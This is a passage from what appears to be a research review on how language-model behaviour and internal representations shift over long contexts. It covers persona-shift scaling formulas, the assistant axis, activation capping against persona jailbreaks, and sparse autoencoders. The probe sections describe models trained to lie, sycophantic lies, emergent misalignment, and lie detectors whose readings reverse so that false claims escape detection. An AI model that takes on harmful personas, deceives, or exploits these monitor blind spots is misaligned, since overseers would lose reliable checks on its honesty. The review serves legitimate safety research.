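| 4 | 0.7% | 13.0% |
| 8 | 5.2% | 52.5% |
| 12 | 28.9% | 89.1% |
| 16 | 75.0% | 98.4% |
| 20 | 95.7% | 99.8% |

Without steering, the first four examples raise the probability by less than one percentage point, while examples 13 to 16 raise it by 46 points. Every example adds the same amount of evidence, so an abrupt change in behaviour doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. The steering would also look nearly harmless in a test without examples, because there it raises the probability only to 2%.

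In the paper's formula, the evidence from each example isn't constant. Earlier research had found that a model's loss on the next example falls as a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let later examples count for less. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1.85, for instance, the first example adds 1.85 and the 14th only about 0.25. The crossing is still at the 14th example, but steering worth +3 now brings it forward to the 5th. Steering worth −3 delays it to the 29th, compared with the 20th when each example adds 0.5. In general, the crossing comes at

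N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

As long as the formula holds, steering against the persona only postpones the crossing.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a certain statement. "Yes" fits the persona for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by always agreeing. The researchers put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and steered the model at a single layer. For each combination of example count and steering strength, they averaged the probability of an in-character answer over 100 prompts. They fitted the formula's four constants to 725 of these averages for each persona and model.

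On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five personas. It was also 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. For the turning point N*, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, took on the personas after only a few examples.

The formula also worked on a version of the swapped-label test that used three labels for financial news. The correlation was 0.96, though Llama needed many more examples than it did for the personas. For traits that the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

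These figures are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the held-out data were steering strengths. In each round, the researchers left out two or three neighbouring strengths and fitted the formula to the others, across the full range of example counts. Most of the predictions therefore fill gaps between measured strengths. The test doesn't show whether the formula can use the first ten examples to predict what will happen at the hundredth, which a developer would more often want to know. High correlations are also fairly easy to get when the probabilities run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and a correlation can be high even if every predicted turning point is late by the same factor.

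Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data, so the model's behaviour in a particular conversation could change well before or after N*.

Steering follows the formula only within limits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the expected pattern held for strengths between −3 and 3 on the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, answers moved towards 50% even after many examples. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The constant a also could not describe a vector whose effect reverses partway through a conversation.

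### Predictions from behaviour alone

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already derived a similar formula without opening the model. For two competing tasks, the expected probability of the next example after n examples is

(P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋).

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the right task and the wrong one, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each gives to an example, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The log-odds of the right task are

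log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn · log(P₊/P₋),

so each example adds a constant amount, as in our simplified case.

Arora and colleagues compared this law with three that don't assume Bayesian learning. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average normalized error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. They also tested the harder kind of prediction on small transformers trained on synthetic data, fitting each law to the first 5% of a learning curve and predicting the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest error, 0.049, followed by a power law at 0.062. This test is closer to what a developer needs, but they didn't report it for the large models.

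Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. According to the fitted law, tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought them back. A short test could therefore be misleading. In our simplified case, if training cuts the prior probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a test without examples will find a tenfold improvement. But the log-odds fall only from −6.9 to −9.2, so the crossing moves from the 14th example to the 19th. To make a bigger difference in long prompts, training would have to change how much each example counts. Further training can do more than lower the prior, since the two kinds of fine-tuning they tried on their small transformers could also change the model's knowledge of the tasks.

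Access to a model's internals has so far added little to forecasts of shifts caused by examples. Without steering, the a·m term disappears and outputs are enough to fit everything else. Bigelow and colleagues use this access to steer the model, which gives them a second way to change its behaviour and lets them test whether the effects of steering and examples add together. They don't read the model's current belief from its activations, which could be more useful because it might reveal a shift before the answers change.

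### Measuring distance from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) present such a measurement for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five instructions for each role. They averaged the activations over each role's answers, then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model's default assistant persona. The resulting direction v is the axis, and the dot product h·v measures how assistant-like an activation h is.

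They then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was trying to get around their training.

This drift may not come from accumulated evidence. The content of the latest user message predicted much of where the next response fell on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change from the previous response (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. But messages in the same conversation tend to be similar, so the latest one may predict the response because it resembles the earlier ones. Researchers could separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones by ending different conversations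 with the same message. The persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues can't settle the question, because all of their examples support the same persona and the formula uses only the number of examples.

Results from longer sessions also complicate the finding about coding. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, covers 23 models and includes a session of 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The benchmark measures drift in behaviour rather than on the axis, so the two results may be about different things.

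Position on the axis is only moderately correlated with later harm. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The first response's position had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, which accounts for 15–27% of the variance. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harm. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual persona, but gives little information about which persona it has moved towards.

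They also used the axis to limit drift, by a method called activation capping. It replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where τ is a threshold. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and h·v is 3, the edit adds 2v. If h·v is 7, nothing changes. Applied at several layers of Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. Without it, these jailbreaks had succeeded at least 65% of the time, so roughly a quarter or more would still have worked.

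The correction from capping grows as the model drifts further, unlike the correction from a constant steering vector. If the harmful behaviour depended only on the position along v, capping could prevent it, rather than just delay it, however many examples the prompt contained. The angels and demons suggest that the behaviour also depends on other factors.

### Whether "belief" names a mechanism

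If belief in a persona is part of the mechanism, researchers should be able to find a quantity in the activations that grows with the number of examples as the formula predicts. Setting that quantity directly should also change the answers by the predicted amount.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, did both in small transformers. In one experiment, each training sequence consisted of rolls of one of three biased dice. The state in the middle layers was close to

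overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a vector for the last roll,

where θ₁ is the typical shift in the state when the first die is in use, and so on. The weights β add up to 1, and they closely followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to the three dice. When the researchers replaced the weights with random ones, the predictions moved towards the matching mixture of dice. The remaining mismatch, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.11 to 0.03. For this network, "belief" is a good name for something inside it. Another transformer, trained on sequences with a hidden string of brackets, kept track of the entire string so far and had no such compact summary.

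Yan and colleagues also measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, using statements by three personas. As the number of statements by one persona in the prompt rose from 0 to 128, that persona's weight rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This looks like a growing belief, but they didn't change the persona weights to see whether the model's answers changed too. The weights must also add up to 1, so they would be divided among these three personas even if the model represented a fourth.

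*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence, though for a different kind of belief. In it, Llama 3.1 8B rated how happy, sad or angry a story was after each sentence. Linear probes on the story text alone predicted these ratings to within about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering changed them. But steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger. The formula for personas assumes that directions for different concepts hardly interfere, which evidently isn't true of emotions.

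Prompts and steering vectors also seem to act differently. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that the strength of a prompt's internal effect varies considerably from token to token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering slightly outperformed prompting for personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) but did much worse for imitating public figures (51.4 to 89.1). The personas in Bigelow and colleagues' study are mostly traits, so their formula may describe the cases where the two methods are most alike. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the steering direction changed sharply when they computed it from prompts that already contained an example, which fits poorly with the idea that examples and steering move the model along one fixed line.

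Another objection is that the learning may not be Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which means that a learner can't expect its own prediction to rise or fall. Bayesian learners must have this property when the order of the data doesn't matter. After two heads and one tail, for example, the ideal coin predictor from the bandit experiments gives heads a probability of 3/5. Another head would raise this to 4/6 and a tail would lower it to 3/6, and the average, weighted by 3/5 and 2/5, is again 3/5. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language models and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Arora and colleagues don't claim that it is, because other laws fit about as well. The discount α also suggests that it isn't, because an ideal learner would weight equally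 informative examples equally.

The formula can still be a useful approximation, but for large language models, "belief" is so far best read as a summary of average behaviour. To test whether it also corresponds to a quantity inside the model, researchers could measure a persona's weight in Llama after 14 examples, set the same weight in a prompt with no examples, and compare the answers. Function vectors pass a similar test on simple tasks. If the answers matched across many questions and example counts, the weight would be a good candidate for the belief in the formula. If they didn't, the examples must also be influencing the answers in some other way, and a monitor that tracked only the weight could miss a shift.

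## A probe for factuality that reverses during a conversation

A monitor that reads a model's activations needs a measurement that means the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the beginning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers fitted a probe that separated true answers from false ones in short prompts. After certain conversations, the same probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic above true ones.

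### Fitting the probe and scoring its margin

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" and "no" are correct equally often, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing the word. They gave Gemma every question twice, once with each answer already filled in, and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This let them include the answer Gemma wouldn't have chosen. They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

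If φ is the probe's score, with higher values for answers it classes as factual, the margin over a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)].

Suppose a conversation is about chakras, the energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions, and we ask two questions before and after it:

| Question | True answer, before | False answer, before | True answer, after | False answer, after |
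|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? (No) | 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Is the idea of chakras older than the telephone? (Yes) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The margin is 5 + 3 = 8 before the conversation and −4 + 1 = −3 after it, which is negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. The margin also doesn't reflect any shift that affects all answers equally. For example, subtracting 2 from every score would leave it unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues saw some shift of this kind, towards "non-factual", in one of their conversations. Such a shift would affect a monitor that uses a fixed threshold.

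### Opposite day

The researchers fitted their first probe on questions asked without any earlier text. They then tested it after a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The exchange continues with two examples, one of which claims that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The probe separated true and false answers less well after the announcement, and after the examples it ranked false answers above true ones. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. Gemma followed the instruction, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

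In an ordinary prompt, the true answer is also the answer an assistant should give, so the probe may have learned to detect the required answer rather than the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a game where the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test. With an ally, the secret bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be detecting either.

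Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random case from one class above a random case from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and complete reversal gives 0. On rival trials, the probe fitted on allies scored 0.006 for the secret bit, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the secret bit on the same activations, so a reversed probe doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it.

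Lampinen and colleagues fixed their probe in much the same way. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and still labelled the true answers as factual, so the new probe had to rely on something that stays the same when the required answers flip. They used this probe for all their main experiments.

### The consciousness and chakra conversations

The first conversation was a published one about whether a language model is conscious. In the second, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, so the researchers replayed the text as if it had. In both cases, the margin for generic facts stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's accuracy changed as follows:

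| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

So the probe reversed on the same topics where Gemma's answers became wrong. The chakra result is clearer than the one from the conversation about consciousness, where the researchers had to decide which answers count as factual. They counted a model's denial of subjective experience as factual, which many people would accept but nobody can check.

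The choice of layer made little difference from about layer 24 onward, where the probe could first detect factuality. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent yes/no answers, was less reliable than the probe. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance even on generic facts.

Refitting a probe for each context can alone produce an apparent reversal. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu found that refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 across 14 prompts, while a single fixed probe never scored below 0.875. Lampinen and colleagues did not refit their probe from turn to turn, so refitting can't explain their result.

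They varied the conversations to see what causes the reversal:

- When they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the probe reversed in a similar way.
- In a scripted argument, one language model claims to be conscious and another denies it. The probe's ranking switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing.
- At the end of the chakra conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the earlier answers and the model criticizes them. The topic margin recovered considerably but stayed below zero. The margin for generic facts unexpectedly fell, although accuracy on them remained at 94.8%.
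- A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had almost no effect. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.

The comparison with stories suggests that it matters whether the model speaks in its own voice. But each story was a single request and reply, while the conversations lasted several turns, so repetition might also explain some of the difference.

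The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version changed little, perhaps because it uses long contexts less. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day results for facts and ethics, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so the researchers had no baseline for testing it further. Their evidence for a reversal during natural conversation therefore comes only from Gemma 3.

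### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think that Gemma's representations change to fit the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The scripted argument is their best evidence. If Gemma had come to believe that it was conscious, it would be odd for the belief to disappear with the next message and return with the one after. The Bayesian formula of Bigelow and colleagues can't distinguish a change of role from a change in knowledge, since a growing "belief" in a persona could be either.

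*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers struggled to get it out of the role. They describe this as a real update to its beliefs about itself. That description seems reasonable for a model's identity, because a system prompt is a normal source of information about it. A conversation in which the model calls itself a god is much poorer evidence about chakras.

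One way to separate the two readings is to challenge the model and see whether it defends what it said. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) did this with models playing historical characters such as Darwin. Its truth probe was scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After light fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B spoke convincingly as the character, but the scores of false claims from the character's era rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended 14.2% of those claims, compared with 64.9% of true claims from the same era. System prompts and in-context examples also changed the model's answers much more than the probe's scores.

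Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, had a larger effect. It raised the scores of false claims denying or endorsing historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in the challenge test. Probe scores and the model's willingness to defend a claim thus tended to rise and fall together. Nobody has yet given Gemma the same challenge after the chakra conversation, though the added self-criticism is a similar test.

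These results also complicate the role-play explanation. If playing a role were enough to reverse a factuality probe, the probe should have reversed when the model played historical characters. But the two studies differ in their models, probes and questions, and in whether the role came from a prompt or developed over several turns. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

### What the retrained probe may have detected

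The opposite-day examples removed one ambiguity from the probe's training data but left another. Someone who plays opposite day gives false answers without holding them to be true. The speaker in the chakra conversation seems to mean what it says. For questions about the topic, the candidates for what the probe detects line up like this:

| Context | Factual answer | Answer expected in the context | Answer the speaker holds to be true |
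|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier text | True one | True one | True one |
| Opposite day | True one | False one | True one |
| Chakra conversation | True one | False one | False one |

The probe was trained only on the first two contexts, where the first and last columns are identical. It may therefore have learned to detect what the current speaker holds to be true, which would explain why it reversed with each change of side in the argument. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

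A later probe with similar training makes this explanation less certain. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas that contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared each persona's false answer with the default assistant's true one. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the two well in Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, but the probes could have done so just by detecting the persona's prompt. When the researchers placed both answers under that prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of another, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

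Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts, negated facts and questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. This is close to opposite-day training, yet the probe scored 0.976 with both answers under the persona's prompt and 1.000 on a test in which the persona privately holds a false belief. Its scores with the personas were at least 0.900 in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B. So a probe trained on questions with forced wrong answers doesn't have to follow a persona's beliefs, at least when a short prompt sets up the persona. They tested only single questions and left long conversations to future work. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would be a useful next step.

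### Lie detectors fitted on short prompts

Suppose a developer fits a lie detector on short prompts and flags every answer that scores below 0. After our example conversation, the detector would miss the false claim that chakras show up on X-rays, which scores 2, and flag the true answer, which scores −2. The developer might check the detector by inserting a few questions with known answers, but these would need to be about the topic of the conversation. The detector would still pass a check on general science, because the scores for generic facts don't reverse.

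For claims that make sense on their own, the developer could also score the same question and answer in an empty prompt and compare the two scores. This would have exposed the change in the chakra conversation. It wouldn't help with a claim about the work in progress, such as "I have run all the tests", because nothing in an empty prompt makes that claim true or false.

Steering has a similar problem. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" in an empty prompt. Steering along it made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. A developer who tests a steering vector in one long conversation can't assume that it will work in another. Sparse autoencoders also depend on a feature keeping its meaning throughout a text.

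The steering experiment doesn't test whether Gemma uses the direction that the factuality probe reads, because the researchers steered before the answer but fitted the probe on activations at the answer. They acknowledge that they have no direct causal test of the probed representation and have not established how it changes. They also studied only a few conversations, and asking a test question may itself have changed the role Gemma was playing.

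Later work on conversations only partly replicates the finding. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's first answers to trivia questions and kept it fixed. After the user disagreed and suggested a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers fell from 0.848 to 0.649, a substantial loss but not a reversal. When the user only asked again, the probe's score rose on wrong answers that the model kept, by 0.32 on questions not used to fit the probe. Tran concludes that in this model the probe's score tracks the answer the model sticks to. Results from Llama 3 8B gave some support for this, but those from four other models did not. Tran also describes an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues (2026) in which two language models work together and one model's assertion shifts the other's representation of whether a statement is true.

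Broader training data has fixed several other probe failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or ethical truth, worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model replaces its own answer with one the user prefers. A probe trained on all of these kinds of data, including the sycophantic lies, did well on each. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes failed when the style of the text changed, and training on varied styles brought their AUROC back to about 0.98 on new styles.

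These repairs make it plausible that a probe could also stay reliable during a conversation if its training data included conversations. The opposite-day retraining is a reason for caution, because it fixed the failure the researchers had anticipated but not the next one. A fair test would train a probe on several long conversations, with the true answers about their topics labelled as factual, and then measure its margin in a conversation on a new topic.

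## Sparse autoencoders and information that builds up over a text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same dictionary to the first token of a conversation and to the ten-thousandth. By then, the model may be representing a topic, a role it has adopted and a task it has inferred from examples. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that standard SAEs are poorly suited to such information because their training treats every token as unrelated to the ones before it.

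### What the penalty assumes about time

Over a whole text, a standard SAE minimizes

Σ (‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ‖zₜ‖₁),

where hₜ is the activation at token t, ĥₜ is its reconstruction and zₜ lists the strengths of the features. Minimizing a loss is the same as maximizing e^(−loss), so we can read the two terms as probabilities. The error term gives the probability of the activations for a given set of feature strengths. The penalty gives the probability of the feature strengths themselves, before we take any activation into account. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, this second probability is a product:

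exp(−λ Σ ‖zₜ‖₁) = exp(−λ‖z₁‖₁) · exp(−λ‖z₂‖₁) · exp(−λ‖z₃‖₁) · …

Probabilities multiply in this way when events are independent, so the objective assumes that the features at one token give no information about the features at the next. Every factor also has the same form, which means the objective assumes that about as many features are active late in a text as at the start. Some SAEs impose this second assumption more directly by keeping exactly K features at every token, or K on average.

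Suppose a feature for sailing has strength 1 at each of 100 tokens in a story about the sea. The penalty is 100λ, the same as if 100 unrelated features had each been active once at strength 1. Shuffling the order of the story's activations wouldn't change the loss either.

Even with an assumption like this, an SAE can learn lasting features. Attention has already put information from earlier tokens into each activation, so a feature can stay active for a whole page if that helps the reconstruction. Demircan and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Llama 3 70B and found features that followed a learning signal through a game. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for lasting information in ordinary SAEs trained on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a feature activated, later activations still extended further than usual along its direction. This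 effect faded more slowly in real documents than in text spliced together from unrelated sentences. In real documents, adding the features from earlier tokens to the reconstruction also reduced its error. The standard objective thus allows an SAE to find lasting information, but it doesn't specifically reward collecting that information in lasting features, and some of it is lost.

### How activations change with position

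Lubana and colleagues measured whether activations behave as the objective assumes. They took activations from the same position in many texts, scaled them to length 1 and computed

dimension = 1 / average of (hᵢ · hⱼ)²,

with the average running over pairs of texts. If the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k and the dimension is k. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the dimension grew steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

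They conclude that a model needs more concepts to describe later tokens, but the measurement doesn't quite show this, because it compares different texts. If every activation contained one feature, and that feature came from a pool of 5 at the start of the texts and a pool of 100 later on, the dimension would rise from 5 to 100 even though each activation still contained only one feature. Texts become more distinct from one another as they go on, so this could account for part of the increase.

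They also found that a combination of the activations at the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Some overlap is inevitable, since 500 random directions would cover about 22% of the variance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and activations from any two texts probably have more in common than random vectors do. The calculation also uses the activation itself to choose the best combination, so the result doesn't mean that 80% of the activation was predictable from the context. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that tokens are independent.

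### How a small budget splits a smooth structure

A fixed number of active features can also hide how activations relate to each other. Suppose the activations vary smoothly over a flat disc, and an SAE can use only one feature per token. It can then reproduce only points that lie along one of its dictionary directions. With 12 directions, spaced 30° apart, each feature has to cover a slice of the disc. A point at 14° gets the feature at 0°, while a neighbouring point at 16° gets the feature at 30°. The two points share no active feature, so their codes look as different as those of points on opposite sides of the disc.

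With two features per token, four directions (right, up, left and down) are enough to reproduce every point exactly. The point at 14° becomes 0.97 right and 0.24 up, and the point at 16° becomes 0.96 right and 0.28 up, so neighbouring points have similar codes again.

Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If activations lie on a smooth surface with more dimensions than the SAE has active features, and the reconstruction error is low, then some neighbouring points must use different sets of features. They suggest this may explain feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. It is less clear whether the condition holds in practice, because the theorem concerns the number of directions in which activations vary around a single point, while the dimension they measured is an average over many different texts.

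### Separating the expected from the new

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

hₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ),

where D is the dictionary. An attention layer computes pₜ as a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens, using the current activation to set the weights. An ordinary SAE then encodes whatever pₜ has left unexplained, which gives nₜ. Only nₜ has to be sparse. In the story about the sea, pₜ might carry the setting from sentence to sentence, while nₜ records that the current word is "mast". The method still assumes that the new parts are independent over time, as Lubana and colleagues point out, but it allows the complete codes to be related.

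They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared it with three kinds of standard SAE. Its normalized reconstruction error on stories, web text and code was about the same as the best standard SAE's, with both ranging from 0.139 to 0.152. The predictable part alone explained 11–17% of the variance, and the new part alone explained 64–66%. Most of what distinguishes one token's activation from another's therefore remains in the ordinary sparse code.

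Luo and colleagues dispute the comparison. They say that the attention layer adds about a billion parameters, that the predictable part can use any number of features at once, and that the method reconstructs activations less accurately than their own at an equivalent budget. They have a rival method to promote, but their objections about the parameter count and the number of features are fair.

### Slow signals, stories and garden paths

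To test whether the predictable part captures lasting information, Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the activations of each story into a slow-changing and a fast-changing signal of roughly equal energy. They then compared which tokens each signal treats as similar with which tokens each code treats as similar, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Slow signal | Fast signal |
|---|---|---|
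| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, but some of it comes from the design, because the predictable part is an average of earlier codes and averaging smooths almost any signal. Using a plain running average of the activations as a baseline would show how much the trained attention layer contributes.

The tests on stories are more informative because they compare the codes with independent labels. GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with sudden changes of event and labelled where each event began. Predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, whereas standard SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. Standard codes tended to group tokens by word, so an "and" in one scene was close to an "and" in another. The method also worked on the chat version of Gemma, although Lubana and colleagues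 had trained it only on the base model. In conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed gradually from one token to the next.

Garden-path sentences lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". When they clustered the tokens, the clusters matched the correct reading for the predictable codes and the misleading reading for the standard codes. The similarity between the subject and the verb was about the same in both kinds of sentence for the predictable codes, but varied greatly for the standard codes. They interpret this stability as a sign that the predictable code retains both readings until the object arrives. However, a code that barely changes with individual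 words would be just as stable, so the clustering is better evidence.

They also used the graph task of Park and colleagues, with nine words on a 3 × 3 grid. The predictable codes showed the grid clearly and the standard codes only partly. The tool may be producing some of this structure itself. Arditi showed that mixing each word's vector with those of its neighbours is enough to make a grid appear, and averaging over recent tokens in a random walk mixes them in this way.

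### Other ways to capture lasting information

Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keep the ordinary encoder and change the training. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level information and reward these features for being similar at adjacent tokens. If that were the only reward, features that never changed would score perfectly. Training therefore also compares each token with tokens from other texts, and adds the loss

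−log [exp(s_own) / Σ exp(s)],

where s_own is the similarity to the previous token of the same text and the sum also includes the similarities to the other texts. With one other text, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.37. Features that never change have a similarity of 1 to everything, which gives a loss of 0.69.

In Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75–76% for two standard types. Its high-level features were better than standard features for identifying the subject of an exam question, and the whole SAE lost little accuracy on parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues trained with a random token from further back instead of the previous one, probes on the smaller Pythia 160M became 11 points better at identifying which text a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

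The Temporal SAE's ordinary encoder is an advantage for studying what a model remembers. It computes features from the current activation alone, so a lasting feature must reflect something in that activation. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, some features from one passage stayed active in the next, which suggests that the model still represented the earlier topic. With Temporal Feature Analysis, a similar result could mean only that the method's own attention layer drew on the earlier passage.

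The same caution applies to the SAE that Luo and colleagues propose, which gives every feature a memory:

sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ.

Here aₜ is the feature's activation at the current token, sₜ is the stored value used for reconstruction, and training sets a separate λ between 0 and 1 for each feature. An activation's influence halves with every token at λ = 0.5 and about every 69 tokens at λ = 0.99. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which features should last, and most turned out to be short-lived.

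Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, take the simplest approach. They average the activations over a whole conversation turn and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. With 128 active features per token, a turn of 250 tokens gives 32,000 feature activations to look through, whereas the turn-averaged SAE gives 128. They used activations from Qwen 2.5 7B as it processed recorded conversations between people and chatbots. In one of these, the chatbot wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the main features of the per-token SAE were about digits and arithmetic.

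A language model then judged the features on 2,000 turns. From the turn-averaged features, it picked the right turn out of ten 73.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the most strongly activated per-token features. But when asked which set described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features in 79.7% of direct comparisons. That preference fell to 50.6%, no better than chance, when Der and colleagues wrote the start of the judge's reply, a common way to control the format. Turn-averaged features also did slightly better on a measure that used no judge (0.663, against 0.647 for the best per-token version). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which summarizes the work, describes its contents as preliminary.

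Averaging also discards the order of the activations within a turn. A turn-averaged SAE can follow changes between turns, but it cannot show when a change happened within one. It would therefore be of little use for finding the example at which a persona takes over if all the examples are in a single message.

### From stored context to behaviour

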